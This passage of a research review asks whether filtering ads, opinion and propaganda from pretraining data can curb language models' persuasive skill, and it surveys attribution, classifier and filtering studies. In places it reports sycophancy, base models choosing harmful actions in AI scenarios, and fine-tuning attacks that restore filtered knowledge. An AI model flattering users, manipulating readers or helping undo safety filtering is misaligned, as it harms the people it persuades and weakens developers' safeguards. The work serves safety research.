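Later researchers have traced more data and a wider range of behavior. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) searched a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens without sampling, but it looked for facts. No published study appears to have traced persuasive writing. The closest is probably *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), because understanding other people is one of the abilities the assembly hypothesis relies on.

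Matlin and colleagues sorted the training data of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, by WebOrganizer's topics and formats, and calculated the average influence of each combination on four multiple-choice tests. Three tests covered science and social science, and the fourth covered everyday social situations. The results for the social test stood out from the rest. Its most influential formats were customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums, and its most influential topics were literature and social life. When the researchers made the model forget the most influential pages on a topic, its score on the social test fell further than when it forgot random pages on the same topic. The same check failed for two of the other three tests.

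None of those formats is advertising, so a model could apparently learn a good deal about people without reading any sales pages. But picking the right answer about how a friend feels is very different from changing the friend's mind. The averages also measure how much a typical page of each kind helps, not how much that kind contributes in total, because the researchers sampled up to 10,000 pages from each combination however common it was. For example, the most influential combination was customer support about literature, which can't be a large part of the web.

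Another weakness of influence functions is that scores based on single outputs can favor pages with similar wording over pages with a similar meaning, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence*. For the library paragraph, the scores might pick out other pages about libraries and miss an appeal to save a swimming pool. Kowal and colleagues instead trace a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a concept. Researchers could try this with a direction for urging the reader to act.

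*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used similar directions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in different training data. The data on people's preferences between answers was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers that models imitate. This is a reason not to assume that a social skill comes from feedback just because feedback can strengthen it.

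Other researchers have studied how the wording of training text changes a model's views. Brazilek and colleagues (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, found that text asserting moral judgments about animals shifted a model's reasoning more than concrete description did. Research on human readers, by contrast, has found that an absorbing story changes more minds than a direct argument. Brazilek and colleagues' result concerns the opinions a model learns rather than its persuasive skill.

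### What removal did in smaller experiments

An influence score also doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed the page. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, treats the score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight. Lee et al. (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that the influence of one piece of text on another can change during training and even reverse. Removing every sales page at once may have a much larger effect than the separate scores suggest, because as long as some pages remain, they can make up for the loss of others.

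In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). Without those sentences, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

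Facts were much harder to remove. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both places, and sentences that mentioned only one if its name was not too common. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Influence scores suggest that the models were piecing answers together from partial clues. Of the ten most influential sentences for a fact, on average only 19% mentioned both things, while 66% mentioned just one.

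Sindlinger and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models never saw phrases like "a beautiful five days" but still learned to accept them, apparently from related constructions. So whether removal works seems to depend on how many other ways a model can learn the same ability. There are few other ways to learn words like "anymore" but probably many to learn persuasion, since stories, explanations, instructions and arguments all overlap with it. That favors the assembly hypothesis. The comparison is loose, though, because recognizing a correct sentence is a far smaller task than writing a good letter. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose patterns that a filter could isolate and that depended on particular examples, and persuasive skill may well lack both properties.

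### Models that have read little advertising

Some existing models trained on unusual corpora offer a cheaper but rougher test. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduces a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, which presumably contains much less advertising than an ordinary web crawl because few companies release their sales copy under an open license. The paper compares Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this collection, with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The comparisons cover knowledge, reasoning and coding.

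Models trained only on historical text can avoid web advertising, but their data may still include other persuasive text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no text published after 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its 260 billion training tokens include newspapers and case law. Newspapers of that period were full of advertisements and editorials, and case law often includes lawyers' arguments.

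Developers of such models mostly test how well they predict text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), for instance, compares models with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930 by how well they predict text from before and after those dates. But Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text did best at giving high probability to answers from the period, yet fell far behind commercial models when they had to write answers themselves. The commercial models have other advantages, such as post-training, but the result suggests that a model that predicts a kind of text well may not write it well.

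A third group of models, including some of Microsoft's early Phi models, was trained largely on textbook-style text that other models had written. They are an imperfect test because those other models were trained on web text, including advertising, and could have reproduced some of its patterns in what they wrote.

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how much any of these models changes people's attitudes. Comma would be the easiest to test, because suitable models for comparison already exist. Researchers could give them all the same light fine-tuning and have people read their messages. If Comma persuaded as well as the others, that would be fairly strong evidence that a model doesn't need much advertising in its training data to learn to persuade. If it did worse, the reason would be hard to identify, because its corpus differs from a web crawl in many other ways.

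### The missing experiment

A proper test would vary only the persuasive text. Researchers would train models on four corpora of equal size: an ordinary web corpus, one with advertising removed, one with both advertising and opinion removed, and one with random pages removed that total as many tokens as the advertising and opinion together. The random removal is a control, because any large deletion might slightly weaken a model, whatever the deleted pages contained.

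To keep the corpora equal in size, the researchers would have to replace what they removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered text on a dangerous subject, trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. This works when a filter removes less than a tenth of the pages. Ads and opinion could be over a quarter of a crawl, so it would be better to start with a larger crawl and fill the gaps with new pages. The new pages should cover the same topics as the ones they replace. Otherwise, removing opinion columns would also remove facts about politics, and the model's messages might persuade fewer people because it had fewer facts to use.

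The models need to be large enough to stay on topic and argue for the right side, which the smallest models in earlier experiments couldn't do. Seven billion parameters should be enough. With 550 billion tokens, pretraining takes

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

operations per model, about three times as many as for Qwen1.5-0.5B. A second, smaller size would also be useful, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text worked better the larger the model was. If the same held for persuasion, a modest effect at 7 billion parameters would understate the effect on a commercial model. Ideally, the researchers would train each model more than once, since two runs on the same corpus can differ by luck, and recruiting more readers doesn't fix that.

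The researchers would then give all the models the same fine-tuning, on examples with no persuasive text. They would keep it light because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested filtering discussion of AI out of pretraining data, found that the benefits of filtering diminished after post-training. Each model would next write messages on many issues, with a new message for every reader. The researchers would measure attitude change against a control group, using enough readers to detect a difference of a point or two. Finally, they would train the models further with feedback on which messages worked, and measure again.

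The table gives invented results, in points of attitude change, to show the pattern that each hypothesis predicts.

| Corpus | Persuasive text | Assembly | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Ads removed | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Ads and opinion removed | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Random share removed | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Full, after feedback | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ads and opinion removed, after feedback | 3 | 9 | 9 |

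Real results would probably fall somewhere in between. A useful summary is the share of the skill that disappears along with the persuasive text,

s = (A_random − A_filtered) / A_random

where A is attitude change after light fine-tuning. If readers moved 6 points after random removal and 4.5 points after the removal of ads and opinion, s would be 25%. Most of the skill would then have come from other text, but the filter would still have had a real effect. If removing ads alone changed nothing and removing opinion as well made the difference, a developer could leave the sales pages where they are.

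Small differences would be harder to interpret, since they could also mean that the filter had missed too much persuasive text. GPT-2 learned some French from the small amount of French text in its training data, and a model might similarly learn persuasion from editorials and appeals that the filter missed. The researchers would therefore need people to read a random sample of the remaining pages and estimate how much persuasive text was still there.

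## Building a classifier to find persuasive text

To remove ads and opinion from a corpus, researchers first have to find them among billions of pages. People can't read that many, and running the largest language models on all of them would cost too much. Researchers usually have a large model label a sample, then train a small classifier on those labels to label the rest, as in WebOrganizer.

### From a labeling rule to a classifier

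Building the classifier starts with a written rule, such as "Mark a page as persuasive if its main purpose is to change what the reader believes or does." This rule covers the headlamp page, the library editorial and the biologist's grant proposal. The measles leaflet is a doubtful case because it mostly explains a disease but also tells parents where to get their children vaccinated. Someone has to decide such cases in advance, or the large model may label them inconsistently.

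Wettig and colleagues gave their Llama models five examples of pages that could each belong to two formats, and explained which format to choose for each. They also shuffled the list of formats for every page, because a language model may favor an option for its place in the list. They recorded the probability the model gave each format as well as its choice, so the classifier could learn which pages were doubtful.

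Their classifier has 140 million parameters, compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama model they used. They trained it first on a million pages labeled by a small Llama model, then on 80,000 labeled by the largest one. Training in both rounds instead of one raised its accuracy in its worst category from 74.1% to 80.5%.

Accuracy here means agreement with the large Llama model. On pages where that model gave one format a probability of more than 75%, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time. But the large model was that confident on only 79% of pages, so the classifier matched a confident label on

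0.79 × 0.918 ≈ 73%

of all pages. The doubtful pages probably include many with mixed purposes, such as a travel essay that ends by recommending a hotel. The large model isn't perfectly consistent either. When the researchers reshuffled the formats and examples, it repeated its own confident choices 97% of the time.

Some of the classifier's mistakes wouldn't affect a persuasion filter. If the filter removes both short ads and product pages, confusing the two makes no difference. But mistaking an editorial for a news article would matter a great deal.

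A classifier built for another purpose may be bad at finding persuasive text, so borrowing one may not spare developers the work of building their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection tested classifiers of page quality. Its staff picked out web pages that were clearly good or clearly bad, including awkward cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. They then measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing would give 50%. The DCLM filter scored 65% and FineWeb-Edu 52%. Reflection's own classifier, trained on several hundred thousand pages labeled by a large model, scored 91%. If two notions of quality differ this much, a quality score is unlikely to also measure persuasiveness.

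### Precision, recall and the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold:

precision = persuasive pages flagged / all pages flagged

recall = persuasive pages flagged / all persuasive pages

Lowering the threshold flags more pages. That raises recall, but it usually lowers precision, because more of the newly flagged pages are harmless.

Suppose that 15% of pages are persuasive and that the classifier catches 90% of them, while wrongly flagging 5% of the other pages. Out of 1,000 pages, 150 are persuasive and the classifier flags 135 of those. It also flags 42.5 of the other 850, on average. Its precision is

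135 / (135 + 42.5) ≈ 76%

so about a quarter of what the developer throws away isn't persuasive text at all.

The 15 persuasive pages that the classifier misses are 1.5% of the original corpus. If pages are about equally long, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would still contain 150 billion tokens of persuasive text after filtering. That is more than half the size of the training set for talkie, the model trained on nothing after 1930. The filter does better when measured by share, since persuasive text falls from 15% of the original corpus to 1.8% of what remains.

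The next table compares this threshold with a more cautious one and a more aggressive one, using invented error rates.

| Persuasive pages caught | Other pages wrongly flagged | Precision | Persuasive tokens left | Other tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 93% | 450 billion | 85 billion |
| 90% | 5% | 76% | 150 billion | 425 billion |
| 99% | 25% | 41% | 15 billion | 2,125 billion |

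Researchers testing where persuasive skill comes from would probably choose the aggressive threshold, to leave as little persuasive text as possible. Their random-removal control would account for the loss of harmless text. A company that also needs its model to write well might not accept a filter that removes a fifth of its corpus by mistake.

In practice, people have to read some of the pages to learn these error rates. Reading flagged pages gives the precision. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed pages are rare among the pages the filter kept. In the middle row of the table, a random sample of 1,000 kept pages would contain about 18 persuasive ones. By chance the number could easily be 10 or 26, so the estimate of leftover persuasive text could range from roughly 80 billion to 220 billion tokens.

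Reflection faced the same problem with a filter for scanned documents, which looked for pages where the scanning software had repeated the same text over and over. Such pages are rare, so its engineers sampled more of the risky-looking ones and then gave each less weight in the final figures. An audit of a persuasion filter could do the same with pages that scored just below the threshold. Reflection's filter caught 92% of the faulty pages and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean ones, but repeated text is much easier to recognize than an author's ulterior motive.

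### How well existing detectors do

Researchers often combine precision P and recall R in one score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both are high. The classifier that caught 90% of persuasive pages with 76% precision would have an F1 of about 0.82.

Tools that sort whole pages by genre come closest to a filter for persuasive text. The register classifier behind the HPLT counts was trained on web pages labeled by people. In 11 languages it was not trained on, its average F1 was 0.66 across all registers. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* also provides the classifier's confidence in each label, so users can choose their own threshold. The English percentages for advertising and opinion use a threshold of 0.4 and would change with a different one.

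Most work on detecting persuasion itself comes from shared tasks, competitions in which research teams work on the same data. The 2020 propaganda task in one such series, SemEval, used 536 news articles in which annotators had marked almost 9,000 passages. Programs had to find the passages and identify which of 14 techniques each one used, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. The best F1 for identifying the technique was 0.62. A 2023 task extended this to 23 techniques and several languages (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026, *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*).

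Scores on the longer list of techniques are lower. The system in *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) has an F1 of 0.41 when all its decisions count equally but only 0.22 when each technique counts equally, because it does much worse on rare techniques than on common ones. A tool for journalists, described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), has nearly the same scores across nine languages, 0.42 and 0.24.

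Large language models don't solve the problem either, and their errors depend heavily on the prompt. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave models whole articles from the 2020 task and asked which techniques appeared. When GPT-4.1 also had to explain its answers, it found 95% of the techniques, but only 37% of the ones it named were present. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the task had the opposite problem, with 72% precision and 45% recall. The best F1 was 0.64, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Creanga and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 2020 winner, but the winner had to label individual passages, so the scores aren't comparable.

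A filter only has to detect whether a text uses a persuasion technique, not identify which one. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this simpler task, using about 4,000 English news items, mostly single sentences. In the full English collection, 28% of the items contained propaganda. Each model's score was the average of its F1 for propaganda and its F1 for everything else. Flipping a coin scored 0.47, GPT-5 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.67. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other items from the collection did best, with 0.74. The hypothetical classifier in the calculation above, which catches 90% of persuasive text and wrongly flags 5% of other text, would score about 0.92 on the same data, so its error rates are optimistic, at least for propaganda in news.

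Newer models may do better, but noisy labels limit how high any score can go. In ProBel's English data, agreement between individual annotators and the final labels was 0.535, where 1 is perfect.

An F1 score can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge texts, exactly half of which were persuasive. A program that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.67. The models scored only a little better than that on English news and diplomats' posts, between 0.74 and 0.76. On arguments from ChangeMyView, they scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than flagging everything.

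That is the same forum where Pauli and colleagues' readers couldn't tell which version of an argument a model had tried to make more persuasive. The labels may be part of the problem. Nearly everyone who replies there is trying to change someone's mind, so a reply labeled "non-persuasive" may be a failed attempt to persuade. Either way, these detectors would be of little use for finding reasoned argument, which could matter more for persuasive skill than advertising does.

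Subtle persuasion is even harder to detect. When Modzelewski and colleagues had language models rewrite the English texts to hide their persuasive intent, the detectors' scores fell by 20% on average, and GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news fell from 0.74 to 0.40. A filter with these weaknesses would remove the most overt persuasive text but leave subtler persuasion in the corpus.

### Why a list of words is not enough

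For some subjects, developers can find most of the relevant pages with a list of words. Specialized biology is full of names for organisms, genes and laboratory methods that rarely appear elsewhere. Suppose one such name appears on 20% of the pages about a rare virus and on one in 100,000 other pages. Even if only one page in 1,000 is about the virus, 95% of the pages containing the name will be about it.

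Persuasion has no such vocabulary. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes an attempt to build word lists for it by having a language model generate terms for each category and people review them. The instructions for formal phrases give "in conclusion", "on the grounds that" and "it follows that" as examples, all of which are also common in court rulings and physics papers. Suppose "in conclusion" appears on 3% of persuasive pages and 2% of other pages. If 15% of all pages are persuasive, then

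(0.15 × 0.03) / (0.15 × 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.02) ≈ 21%

of the pages with the phrase are persuasive, compared with 15% of pages picked at random. The phrase is almost useless as a filter. Combining hundreds of phrases would help, but mainly with writing that sounds persuasive.

Piskorski and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify persuasion techniques from wording alone. They trained it on strings of three to five letters from passages of Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates that annotators had already marked as persuasive. It did fairly well on loaded language, meaning emotionally charged words, with an F1 of 0.60 in Bulgarian and 0.68 in Polish. It also recognized repetition. For straw man arguments, which misstate an opponent's position, its F1 was 0.06 in Bulgarian and 0 in Polish. The average F1 over all 25 techniques was below 0.2 in both languages.

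A word list would therefore probably remove an angry column about the library and keep a calm one with the same goal. A model trained on the filtered corpus might use less heated language, but it would still have plenty of arguments to learn from.

### Pages, lines and tokens

Building a filter also requires choosing what unit of text to remove. For example, a 600-token page with a recipe for onion soup might have 90 tokens advertising a cooking pot between the ingredients and the method: "Cheap pans burn your onions. This one won't, and it's 20% off until Sunday."

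Wettig and colleagues label each page by the format that takes up most of it, and they count recipes as tutorials. A filter based on these labels would keep the whole recipe page, including the sales pitch. A stricter filter that removed any page containing a pitch would also discard 510 tokens of harmless recipe.

Cutting by line removes the sales pitch and keeps the text about soup. However, a classifier that sees one line at a time has less context. By itself, "Cheap pans burn your onions" looks like cooking advice, and only the next sentence shows that it is meant to sell a pot. Cutting by token is more precise and could remove "20% off until Sunday" while keeping the rest of the line. But someone would have to judge whether each word is persuasive, and people already disagree about entire texts.

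Filtering parts of a document instead of the whole helps most when the persuasive part is separate from the rest, as in the recipe. But in the food bank's letter, almost every sentence supports the request for money. A line filter would either remove nearly all of the letter or leave in the story and arithmetic that make the request persuasive.

*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) is the most detailed test of line filtering. The researchers wanted to improve the quality of FineWeb, a large web corpus that its developers had already cleaned. They gave GPT-4o mini 20,000 FineWeb pages in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines, and it either marked each line as clean or wrote its own label for the problem. They then discarded labels that were too rare or that mostly applied to good text, and used another model to group the remaining 382 into eight categories.

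Of 328,472 lines, 86% were clean and 2.2% were promotion or spam. Errors and bad formatting made up 4%, and the rest were things like citations, menus and legal notices. When two people checked the labels on 50 pages, their agreement with GPT-4o mini averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Henriksson and colleagues then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score every line in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb for how likely it was to be clean. Removing lines that scored below 0.5 cut the corpus by 8%, and removing those below 0.9 cut it by 25%. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original and both filtered versions, five times each, and tested them with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the sensible ending for a short description. The models trained on filtered data scored slightly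 higher, and they matched the best score from the original data about 6,000 training steps sooner, which is 32% fewer steps.

So it is feasible to filter a corpus line by line, and doing so didn't hurt this small model on this test. But the experiment gives little evidence about persuasion. The filter removed promotional lines along with menus and citations, so we can't tell what effect removing the promotion had. The researchers also didn't compare their filter with removing random lines, and HellaSwag doesn't test whether a model can persuade anyone.

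The printed examples are more revealing. One of the highest-scoring lines is an invitation, "I'd love it if you'd visit and give me your impressions and/or suggestions". Another says that a runner hopes to encourage other people to be active. One of the lowest-scoring lines is a header announcing a press release. A filter like this removes the header from a press release but may well keep the text, because well-written promotion looks like any other good prose.

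### A filter for manipulative text only

Most people don't object to a food bank asking for money, so a developer might prefer to remove only manipulative text, which persuades by deceiving readers or exploiting their weaknesses. This would keep most editorials and honest advertising in the pretraining data, but it would make the text harder to label correctly.

The line "Only 6 left" on the headlamp page is useful information if the shop has six headlamps, but a trick to hurry the customer if it has 600. The words are the same in both cases, so no classifier can tell them apart from the page alone. It would need the shop's stock records. Other cases require a fact-check, or knowledge of who paid for an article, as with the state-media report on the party meeting.

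Scores for detecting manipulation follow this pattern. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) tested a detector on social media posts from the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its F1 was 0.78 for loaded language, which is visible in the text. It was 0.47 for cherry-picking (leaving out inconvenient facts), 0.29 for straw man arguments, and 0.22 for bandwagon appeals, which urge people to do something because everyone else does. Piskorski and colleagues found that straw man arguments are also among the hardest techniques for human annotators to mark reliably, because the annotator has to remember what the other side really said.

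Manipulative text is also rarer than persuasive text, which lowers precision even if the classifier is just as good. If 1% of pages are manipulative, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its precision is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

so more than five of every six pages it removes would be innocent.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave many honest appeals and arguments in the corpus. A model could learn from these how to persuade, and someone could then ask it for dishonest arguments. The filter might change which facts and habits a model learns, but it would be a poor way to reduce persuasive skill in general.

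### What developers report filtering

Developers already filter pretraining data for safety, but they mostly target content other than persuasive text. In the Beam report, Reflection says it removed or redacted personal data and filtered out "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual or graphic material. It also removed duplicates, partly to reduce memorization. It promises filters for individual harms in future models but doesn't name the harms. It assessed Beam for four severe risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.

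Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is briefer and mentions filtering out certain personal information and other sensitive data. The policies it lists for the finished models cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content and hate speech. Neither company lists persuasion or propaganda.

Both companies may still remove much persuasive text unintentionally, since quality filters tend to cut advertising. Reflection's quality classifier reduced its English web text from 14.9 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, after simpler rules had already removed more than two thirds of it. A persuasion filter that removed 18% of a corpus, as in the example with 90% recall, would not be unusually large by comparison.

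## Judging whether filtering can remove a skill

Filtering may not produce a model that can't write propaganda, even if a developer would gladly remove 18% of a corpus to get one. The filtering experiments with the best results all removed subjects, such as virology or medicine, but people can write persuasively about any subject.

### Filtering out biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, a team from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A Llama model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics, and the researchers dropped every page that contained at least two. This strong filter removed 8.42% of the pages from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a final stage that used more instructive text. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the original text and on filtered versions.

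The main test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about virology, genetic engineering and related topics. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of them right, so the researchers also used a version in which they didn't show the model the list of options and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

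They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but didn't make the filtered models better at answering the dangerous questions.

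Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions that anyone could answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, which showed that they could still read and use facts they had never learned.

Rathi and Radford worked with smaller models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They expressed the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown,

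slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the compute that went into the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute that an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Removing individual tokens gave one of more than 7,000, so the model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

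A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't by itself show that a skill is gone, because loss falls slowly as compute (C) grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a slowdown of 30 means 19% higher loss on medical text, and a slowdown of 7,000 means 56% higher loss. The exam results are easier to interpret. After fine-tuning to answer questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. When they wrote their own answers, they made errors such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine didn't fall, though token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly.

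### How quickly a filtered subject comes back

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The largest model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as a model that had gone through unlearning after pretraining. With document filtering, the model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one.

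Those are ratios, and the absolute amounts can be tiny. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters. Their largest document-filtered model, which had already trained on about 20 billion tokens, matched the unfiltered one after another 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. With token filtering, it took 230,000 tokens.

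In one experiment 100,000 tokens undid a filter, while in another 300 million did not. The most likely reason is that the tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as before, and papers have a standard order, stock phrases and familiar abbreviations that a model can pick up from a few examples. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, each of which a model has to come across somewhere. The models also differed in size and the filters in design, so this explanation is a guess.

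If the guess is right, a persuasion filter could be easy to undo, because fundraising letters, like medical papers, have a standard order and stock phrases. If a filtered model picked these up as quickly as Glarou and Jaggi's model picked up the style of medical papers, 250 letters of 400 tokens each would be enough training data. If persuasive skill is more like a large collection of facts, relearning it would take much longer. Nobody has measured how quickly a filtered model relearns persuasion.

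An attacker would also have no trouble finding persuasive text. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand, so the main obstacle is getting suitable data. The public datasets and tests of dangerous knowledge it used cost more than $200,000 to make. Persuasive text, by contrast, is free, and much of it arrives as unsolicited email.

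Glarou and Jaggi's own proposal is to go beyond filtering and train the model against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most clearly medical documents in the opposite direction, so as to raise the loss:

θ ← θ + s × ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss on the medical documents and s is the size of the step. With this addition, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. The damage was concentrated in medicine but didn't stop there. The loss on correct answers to exam questions rose by 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for other subjects. The closest neighbors of persuasive text are essays, journalism and speeches, so a developer who trained a model to be bad at predicting editorials would be taking a considerable risk with its prose.

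### Toxic text as a contrary case

Filtering has worked less well against toxic and other harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They then gave each model safety training, fine-tuned it on school math problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on all the pages complied 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a model pretrained on only the safest pages.

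Rewriting the riskier pages worked better than deleting them. When Maini and colleagues had a language model turn these pages into educational text that explained the risks, the rate fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. They suspect that the model trained on only the safest pages had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

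In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the corpus. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text, but they were also better at recognizing toxicity. The researchers then steered the models during generation by shifting their internal state away from the direction that corresponded to toxic language. With steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

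Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so a rare concept shares its direction with unrelated ones. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction, which makes it easier to find and suppress without affecting anything else. If persuasion works the same way, a model trained on many sales pages might be easier to stop from making unrequested sales pitches than a model trained on none.

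### A proposed line between knowledge and propensity

The results on biology and on toxicity seem to conflict, and *Deep Ignorance* proposes a way to reconcile them. Dangerous biology is precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small part of its corpus. Toxicity and a willingness to comply with harmful requests are propensities, general tendencies in behavior that a model can show without any particular knowledge. On this view, filtering can durably remove the knowledge but not the propensities. *Deep Ignorance* also ran its own attacks on models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

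The researchers present this as a hypothesis. They arrived at it by comparing experiments that used different models, corpora and tests. No experiment has filtered both a body of knowledge and a propensity out of the same corpus with the same method and compared the results.

A later experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Researchers removed discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and then gave the filtered and unfiltered base models scenarios in which the model was an AI choosing between two actions. The unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. A tendency to choose the harmful action is surely a propensity, so filtering can weaken a propensity, at least in a base model.

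Adding text worked much better than filtering. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered corpus, equal to about 1% of the data, lowered the rates to 9% and 6%. A developer could probably use this method to reduce a model's inclination to manipulate people, by adding stories about an AI that informs them honestly. It is harder to see how the method would reduce persuasive skill. The obvious text to add would be bad fundraising letters, but the model might still write a good one if a user asked for it.

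### Where persuasion falls

Persuasive skill doesn't fit either side of the proposed line between knowledge and propensities. It resembles knowledge because it gives a model an ability, and a model either has enough of it to change readers' minds or doesn't. But it may not depend on any particular set of facts, which would make it more like a propensity. Without classifying it, one can still ask whether persuasion has the features that made biology and medicine possible to filter.

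| | Dual-use biology | Medicine | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus that a filter removed or would remove | 8% to 9% of pages | 20% of tokens, in Glarou and Jaggi's filter | Perhaps a quarter or more for ads and opinion alone |
| Words that give it away | Many names of organisms, genes and methods | Many names of diseases and drugs | Hardly any |
| Whether a model could work it out from other text | Rarely, since much of it consists of experimental results | Partly, from biology | Probably to a large extent |

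Persuasion does badly on all three criteria. The share of the data that a filter removes matters least, because a developer with a large enough crawl can replace that data. Medicine wasn't especially rare in Glarou and Jaggi's educational web pages either.

Persuasive text has no distinctive vocabulary, which makes it harder to find and also makes it harder to train a filtered model to refuse requests for it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused anything else. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. A model trained without fundraising letters would still have seen "please", "give", "before" and "Friday" often in other text,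 so it would have no such easy way to recognize a request for propaganda.

The most serious difference is that a model may be able to assemble persuasive skill from other text. A model can't work out which mutation turned up in a particular experiment by reasoning about cell biology, so somebody has to have written it down. Under the assembly hypothesis, persuasion needs no such source, and the filtering experiments give this hypothesis some indirect support.

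In one such experiment, described in *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained image generators from scratch on images that four separate classifiers had all judged safe. Nearly 14% of the pictures these models produced in tests were still unsafe. The classifiers may have missed some unsafe images, but a model can presumably also combine innocent things in ways not found in its training images, as writers can with text.

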